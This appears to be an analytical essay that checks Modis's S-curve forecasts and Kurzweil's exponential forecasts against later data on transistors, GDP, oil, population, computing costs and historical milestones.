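Modis allowed for a second wave of growth, since he thought it unreasonable to expect the 33% ceiling to last forever. He reasoned that fast and slow periods last about equally long, so a decade of slow growth should follow the decade of rapid growth. This forecast was better than the ceiling because it had a date, but it also failed, as the share of people online outside the US and the EU roughly tripled in the decade he expected to be slow.

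### Transistors

Modis expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to double at most three more times. On his graph he marked Intel's forthcoming Poulson processor, which he took as evidence for the S-curve and against the exponential. Poulson came out in 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors, and three doublings from there would give about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion on a single piece of silicon, according to AppleInsider, which is about 30 times as many as Poulson had. The comparison isn't perfect, because the M3 Max includes a large graphics processor and Poulson was a server chip, but this can't account for most of the difference.

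Poulson was roughly on the historical trend for transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and doubling every two years from there gives 3.3 billion in 2012, within 10% of Poulson's count. Poulson probably fell short of Modis's exponential because he derived it from the early part of an S-curve that he forced to flatten by the late 2020s, instead of fitting it to the data. Modis also saw a sign of slowing in the change in Moore's law from a doubling every year in 1965 to every two years in 1975, but the pace then stayed close to two years for almost four decades.

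Growth in transistor counts has slowed a little since 2012. A doubling every two years from 1971 would have put about 150 billion transistors on a die by 2023. Larger totals now come from joining dies, because chipmaking machines can expose only a limited area at a time. Apple reached 184 billion in the M3 Ultra by linking two single-die M3 Max chips. The M5 Ultra, which Apple (2026) announced in August, has four dies, two from each M5 Max chip inside it. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, most of them on two large dies, but it is a graphics processor and so outside Modis's category. If designers keep adding dies instead of packing more transistors onto each one, the count per die could still flatten by the late 2020s as Modis expected, though at a much higher level.

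### US GDP

Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to US GDP in constant dollars and got chi-squares of 1112 and 3250, respectively. He concluded that GDP had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve. The logistic fits better, but both values are far too high for a decent fit, since the official annual figures start in 1929 and would have given him only about 80 data points. No smooth curve can follow GDP through the Depression and the Second World War.

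The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, but the yearly increase in dollars shrinks only after the midpoint. So if Modis was right, the US economy should have grown by a smaller dollar amount each year since 2013. Real GDP, in 2017 dollars, rose by about $280 billion a year between 2000 and 2012 and by about $490 billion a year between 2012 and 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The financial crisis lowered the earlier figure, but the later one also exceeds the $400 billion a year of the 1990s.

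Modis was right that a single exponential describes the American economy poorly. Growth averaged about 3.2% a year from 1947 to 2012 and has averaged 2.4% since. Twelve years of data are too few to tell whether the slowdown reflects an S-curve with its midpoint further ahead or steady growth at a lower rate.

### Windows

Modis put Windows XP, which lasted just over five years, at the middle of the S-curve for Windows. Vista lasted 57% as long as XP, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. He used his table linking shorter life cycles to saturation to estimate that the technology would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012.

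Windows release cycles stayed short for a while, with Windows 8 in October 2012 and Windows 10 in July 2015. But Windows 11 didn't come out until October 2021, more than six years after Windows 10, and it still had no successor at the end of 2025.

With these dates, Modis's method puts the middle of the curve at about 2018, halfway through Windows 10's life, rather than about 2004, halfway through XP's. Because the curve is symmetrical, its end moves twice as far, from the late 2020s to the 2050s.

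The method may not measure anything here. Microsoft kept updating Windows 10 under one name, so version numbers are a poor guide to how fast the software was changing. Modis also wrote, just before applying the method, that life cycles become longer as an industry matures, so he could have taken a long-lived Windows 10 as a sign of exhaustion too.

### Oil and population

Modis used US oil production as his example of a nearly complete S-curve. He put cumulative production at 7% of the ceiling in the early 1930s and 20% in 1951. On a logistic curve, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises in a straight line, where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached, so these two points determine the whole curve. It would have been about 92% complete at the start of 2012, with another 4% of the ceiling to come by the end of 2024. The ceiling on his graph is below 250 billion barrels, so that 4% is about 10 billion barrels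 at most.

The United States produced about 50 billion barrels in those years, according to the US Energy Information Administration, roughly a quarter of what it had produced from 1859 to 2011. Modis's S-curve implied that annual production would be dwindling, but it reached a record of more than 13 million barrels a day in 2024, because horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing had made it profitable to extract oil from shale. The curve may still describe the older kind of oil field fairly well, but Modis had fitted it to all American oil.

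Of Modis's forecasts, the one for world population has held up best. He fitted a logistic curve to the years 1900 to 2009, and it flattens at about nine billion. Growth has continued to slow, and ITU's figures imply 8.3 billion people in 2026. The UN's 2024 projections show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, about 15% above Modis's ceiling, and then falling slightly, which a logistic curve never does.

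US road deaths, which Modis thought society held near 24 a year per 100,000 people, were down to about 12 by 2023.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate early

Nearly all of these ceilings were too low, which is the bias in fitted S-curves that Modis had warned about in 2007. A logistic curve falls short of its early exponential by a fraction p, which is also the fraction of the ceiling reached so far (the penetration). Dividing the present level by p gives the ceiling, so when p is small, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. If p is 10%, give or take 5 percentage points, the ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to 20 times the present level. At the midpoint, where p is 50%, the same error puts the ceiling between 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level.

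The estimated ceiling on transistor counts depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the underlying doubling time is exactly two years, starting from the 2,250 transistors of 1971, the M3 Max is 39% below the exponential, which implies a ceiling of about 240 billion transistors per die. If the doubling time is 2.05 years, the shortfall is only about 5% and the ceiling is 1.7 trillion. At 2.1 years, a doubling time just five weeks longer than the first, the M3 Max is above the exponential and there is no sign of a ceiling. Two chips are too few to fit a curve to, but adding more doesn't remove the problem, because the doubling time and the ceiling have to be estimated from the same data.

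The most striking case is the ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, to be reached by about 2700, that Modis got from two thousand years of population data. His uncertainty of up to 75%, at 90% confidence, gives a range of roughly 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. Even the bottom of that range is almost fifty times the nine billion from his other fit. The range allows for scatter in the data, on the assumption that one logistic curve is correct. It doesn't allow for the choice of period, which changed the answer nearly two hundredfold. (Modis also writes that the larger curve is 23% complete. That must be a mistake, since 23% of 1.75 trillion is 400 billion people.)

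Modis reconciled the two fits by suggesting that the present S-curve might be one step in a much larger one. That is possible, but growth would then only pause at nine billion, and the fit cannot distinguish a pause from a permanent limit. Shale restarted growth in American oil production after it had seemed to reach its final ceiling. No curve fitted to earlier production could have predicted this, because the production data lacked the necessary information about drilling.

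### What the misses count against

Modis set the ceiling for internet use too low, but a logistic curve was still the right kind to use. The share of people online can't exceed 100%, and in high-income countries, where ITU puts it at 93%, it has almost stopped rising. He was more seriously wrong about GDP, because he expected the yearly increases to shrink and they grew.

A defender of the S-curve can always move the midpoint or add another curve, as Modis did with population. No data can then refute the claim that every exponential eventually flattens, but the claim doesn't help forecast when growth will stop. To be useful, it needs dates and levels, which Modis supplied. He predicted a lull of about 20 years in the improvement of microchips and PC operating systems, followed by a new round of growth from about 2030, but the lull hasn't come, at least for microchips.

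People who extend exponentials have forecast no better. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Most of these trends have little to do with Kurzweil's thesis. He had objected that they were the wrong measures, and if he was right, they don't support his thesis when they go against Modis's expectations. More people being online or Texas producing more oil doesn't bring superhuman intelligence closer. GDP is somewhat more relevant, since Kurzweil's book plots it as an exponential, and machines that transformed the economy should make it grow much faster. Growth of 2.4% a year up to 2024 shows no sign of such an acceleration.

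The transistor trend matters most, because Modis had argued that it was close to its end. The trend has continued, but that supports only part of what Kurzweil claims. As Fisher and Severini describe his account, each S-curve in the chain is steeper than the one before. Growth in transistors per die has not sped up. The count doubled about every 2.0 years from 1971 to Poulson and about every 2.2 years from Poulson to the M3 Max. Kurzweil would reply that the price-performance of computing is what counts.

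## Kurzweil's forecasts and the arrival of AI as a milestone

### The falling price of computing

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil updated his main series. He reported that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. The two figures are consistent, because an 11,200-fold increase takes about 13.5 doublings, and 13.5 doublings in 18 years is one every sixteen months, or growth of 68% a year.

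Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found slower growth. It added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided the total by their cost in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, gave longer doubling times for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

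| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 18 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best machines, 2005–2023 (Kurzweil) | 16 months | 68% | 11,200 times |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 49% | about 1,300 times |
| GPUs for machine learning (Epoch AI) | 2.1 years | 39% | about 380 times |
| GPUs in general (Epoch AI) | 2.5 years | 32% | about 150 times |

Part of the difference may come from what each side counts. Kurzweil plots the best price-performance available, while Epoch's newer figure averages over everything sold, most of it from Nvidia, which has high margins. Epoch also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic, which offsets speed gained by using less precise arithmetic. Three years is also a short period, and growth was uneven. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's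 Blackwell chips took over. But a longer comparison gives much the same rate. Epoch puts Nvidia's GB300 at 37 times the value for money of the P100 from 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years over nine years.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a defence of Kurzweil's graph, argues that doubling times of two or three years are poor guides to the future, and points to an almost unbroken trend from 1900 to 2023. That trend is good evidence against an early ceiling, but weaker evidence for Kurzweil's further claim, in his reply to Modis, that the growth is speeding up. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, puts the total improvement at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, an average of one doubling every eighteen months. A doubling time of sixteen months is only slightly shorter than that, and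 Epoch's figures are longer.

Cheaper computing also explains less of the recent AI boom than Kurzweil's law would suggest. By Epoch's figures, the AI chips sold in 2025 had about twelve times the combined performance of those sold in 2023. Performance per dollar rose about 2.4-fold between those years, and spending rose about fivefold. Spending can't keep growing at that pace for long, so growth in total performance could slow sharply even if performance per dollar keeps growing exponentially.

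### Grading the predictions of 1999

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 predictions himself and counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, scored the forecasts much lower in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the marks from nine assessors, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He and two colleagues later used the 1999 predictions as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights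 and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, using 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom marked every statement. This time about 24% of the marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 65% were "false" or "weakly false". "False" alone made up half of all marks.

These percentages depend on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads stayed mostly conventional, and Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, though the second took no foresight. Guessing should score below 50%, since many of the predictions are quite specific. The percentages also depend on the date of grading. Two forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, were false in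 2019 but true a year later because of the pandemic.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were more accurate about software than about hardware. All the assessors who marked them agreed that five were false, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Kurzweil also expected chips built from carbon nanotubes, but silicon still dominates. Usable speech recognition and machine translation did arrive, though late in the period, and neural networks came into wide use, although few people in 1999 expected much from them.

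Kurzweil's failed nanotube forecast bears directly on his dispute with Modis. He had relied on a new technology taking over when the old one reached its limits, but nanotubes did not replace silicon. The price of computing kept falling anyway because engineers found more ways to improve silicon chips, so the trend he predicted held up better than his explanation of how it would continue.

### 2029 and 2045

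In the same 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human. Alan Turing had not set detailed rules for the test, and Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote stricter ones for a bet. Kurzweil has also made a broader forecast, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by the same year.

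With three years left, the first version looks likely to come true. Kurzweil points out that a machine taking the test would have to hide its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics would reveal that it isn't human. According to The New Republic's review, an AI had to hide its abilities in 2024 to seem convincingly human, and models have improved since.

The second version is further off because "everything" includes nursing a patient and mending a roof, which need capable robots as well as software. Modis's objection that machines would rival only "cerebral" intelligence has some force against this version, but none against the Turing test, which involves only typed conversation.

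Nobody can check the 2045 forecast yet. It differs from the 2029 forecast because the Singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, requires people to merge with machines. He expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him giving the factor as a billion, so his date has varied much less than his estimate of the size of the change.

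Superhuman AI could arrive on time without fulfilling Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. A better early sign would be progress toward the simple brain–computer interfaces he expects by about 2034, which would affect daily life as much as smartphones do now. His record gives some reason to doubt the 2045 date, because it depends on biology and nanotechnology. His older forecasts did relatively well on software, which matters most for the 2029 date.

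### How much computing is possible

Modis's and Kurzweil's ultimate limits for computing power differ by 25 orders of magnitude. In his 2006 review, Modis used one of Kurzweil's graphs to estimate that computing power would reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. He took that year as the knee of the curve, allowed less than a hundredfold growth after it, and concluded that computing power would never reach 10²⁵. Kurzweil had written of 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

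Modis's arithmetic doesn't quite work, since a hundred times 6 × 10²³ is 6 × 10²⁵. The smaller factor of 14 from his 2012 chapter does give a limit below 10²⁵, about 8 × 10²⁴. The larger problem is that he placed the knee inconsistently. When he discussed milestones in the same review, he followed Kurzweil and placed it in the present. If he had done the same for computing, the ceiling would have been less than 100 times the 2005 level, and price-performance would have passed it by 2023 even at the slowest rate in the table above. His limit is Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which Modis said he doubted, multiplied by a factor from other cases, with no separate basis in physics or economics.

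Today's largest machines are well short of either figure. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list in late 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The record would have to double every thirteen months to reach 6 × 10²³ by 2045.

AI chips have far more computing power in total. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that all those sold from 2023 to 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is about a thirtieth of the 2045 figure and a five-hundredth of Modis's limit. If buyers kept spending at the 2025 rate and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the combined capacity of chips sold since 2023 would pass his limit of 10²⁵ around 2039. This makes 10²⁵ seem low for a permanent limit, but it wouldn't refute Modis, because he was extending a trend in single computers and supercomputer rankings use more precise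 64-bit arithmetic.

Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰ is even less testable. Starting from 6 × 10²³ in 2045 and doubling every sixteen months, computers would need more than a century to reach it.

Neither limit matters much for Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. His upper estimate for simulating the brain was 10¹⁶ operations per second, and at average late-2025 prices, the chips for that much 16-bit computing cost about $114,000. A small company can now afford that much raw computing power, so the remaining obstacles are mainly software and training. Kurzweil had likewise said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient.

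### Five missing milestones, then one

The two curves that Modis fitted in 2002 also gave dates for the next turning points in history. In a 2020 update, Modis noted that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. Two years later he listed five predicted milestones, for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021 (the first date differs because of rounding), and again found that none had appeared. He took this as confirmation that change was about to slow.

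The five misses rule out the exponential in milestone number, which required infinitely many milestones by about 2020. They provide little evidence about Kurzweil's own forecast, which he based on computing.

The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033. In the 2022 paper, Modis suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. In 2025 he accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the curve had predicted. He deserves some credit for naming AI in advance, but his method supplies only dates, and his list was so broad that he could have counted several other developments as a success.

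The gap between the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023 is 28 years. The logistic forecast was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 13.4, so the logistic was closer, with an error of 10 years compared with 14.6. But the gap was also much shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so change was still accelerating by Modis's own measure.

The 28-year gap is a bigger problem for Modis's 2002 curve than a ten-year miss suggests. The maximum height of a logistic life cycle is Ma/4, which with his constants is 0.1375 × 0.7735/4, or 0.0266. Complexity is 1 divided by the gap, so the shortest possible gap on the curve is about 37.6 years. A 28-year gap gives a complexity of 0.0357, about a third above the predicted maximum.

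The comparison between the two curves also depends on when AI "arrived":

| Event taken as the arrival of AI | Gap from 1995 | Closer curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, a neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 17 years | Exponential |
| 2017, researchers publish the transformer, the design behind current language models | 22 years | Exponential |
| 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release | 28 years | Logistic |

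The conclusion changes for any date before about the end of 2020. Korotayev's hyperbola also gives a gap of almost exactly 17 years after 1995, although he expected the pace to slow.

Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its impact, not from the first discovery, which favours 2023 for AI. This is reasonable, and few people outside the field felt much impact in 2012. But he doesn't apply the rule evenly. His milestone for about 1950 includes the structure of DNA and the transistor, which changed most people's lives a good deal later. His full label for the new milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Social media had spread through daily life long before 2023. Modis usually averages the dates in a cluster, and doing so here would make the milestone earlier and closer to the date expected from exponential growth.

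Even the 2012 date would make the exponential fit only one more milestone. The gaps it predicts after 2012 keep shrinking, so all its predicted milestones would again be past by about 2024.

### A peak that moves with the data

Modis then fitted a new curve to 128 dates, leaving out everything before the domestication of fire. The dates came mostly from four lists. Carl Sagan wrote one, Paul Boyer wrote another, and Modis had made the third with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. ChatGPT generated the fourth, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. The three older lists predate the AI boom, so the choice of AI as a milestone must have come from ChatGPT, the scientists or Modis himself.

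The dates reduced to 14 milestones, from fire to AI. Modis fitted a logistic life cycle twice, once to all 128 events and once to the 56 that appeared at least twice. The peak fell at milestone 13.75 in the first fit and 13.71 in the second. He put the next milestone in 2052 or 2050 and the one after that in 2092 or 2085. (The first set of dates doesn't quite follow from the constants he prints, which give 2049.)

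In 2002 the peak had been at 27.89 out of 28, so both times it came just before the newest milestone. Its calendar date moved from about 1990 to about 2015, a shift of about 25 years between papers published 23 years apart.

One would expect this if the fit were reacting to the end of the data. For most of the range, the points follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where a logistic and an exponential are indistinguishable. When the latest gaps shrink a little less than the earlier ones did, the program fits the shortfall as the peak of a bell curve. If the next milestone also comes sooner than the curve allows, the peak has to move again. A peak might be near, but a method that would have indicated one in 2002 and again in 2025 can't distinguish a peak from a slight slowdown in growth.

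*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, from May 2026, lists milestones with gaps of 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years from the Renaissance onwards. No gap since fire is longer than the one before it, and the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve.

Modis reports that his curve fits the data well, with an R² of 0.98, the statistic he had criticised Kurzweil for using. To avoid the fault he had found in it, he also checks that the fitted and observed values agree in size. But the early complexity values are so small that the last four or five points determine nearly the whole result, and the curve has three adjustable constants. He no longer compares the curve with an exponential.

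Modis's assumption that milestones are equally important causes more trouble with AI than with older milestones. Because he calculates a milestone's complexity from the time until the next one, the early arrival of AI raised the complexity of the Internet, and nobody can calculate AI's own contribution until another milestone occurs. He also assumes that AI matters about as much as the printing press or the Internet. Kurzweil's central claim is that AI will matter far more, so Modis is assuming an answer to the point in dispute.

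Modis also has an argument that doesn't depend on the milestone fit alone. He estimates that world population grew fastest in 1997 and that complexity follows population growth by 23 to 25 years, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that a falling population means less innovation. This is a plausible cause of a slowdown as long as people do the innovating. If machines take over much of that work, as Kurzweil expects, the birth rate will matter less.

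In the May 2026 paper, Modis keeps the same milestones and fit but is more cautious. He calls the method a "heuristic indicator" and says it "remains an open question" whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. Later in the paper he is less cautious and describes the curve as beginning an "inevitable descent".

The date of the next milestone could help distinguish the two views. Since the domestication of fire, each gap between milestones has been shorter than the one before, by an average factor of about 2.2. If that continued, the next milestone would come around 2036, rather than in 2050 as Modis's bell curve predicts. A date in the 2030s would again move the peak of his curve later. A date near 2050 would fit the curve, but the gap would be about 27 years, no longer than the last one. The first clearly longer gap in his forecast runs from 2050 to 2085.
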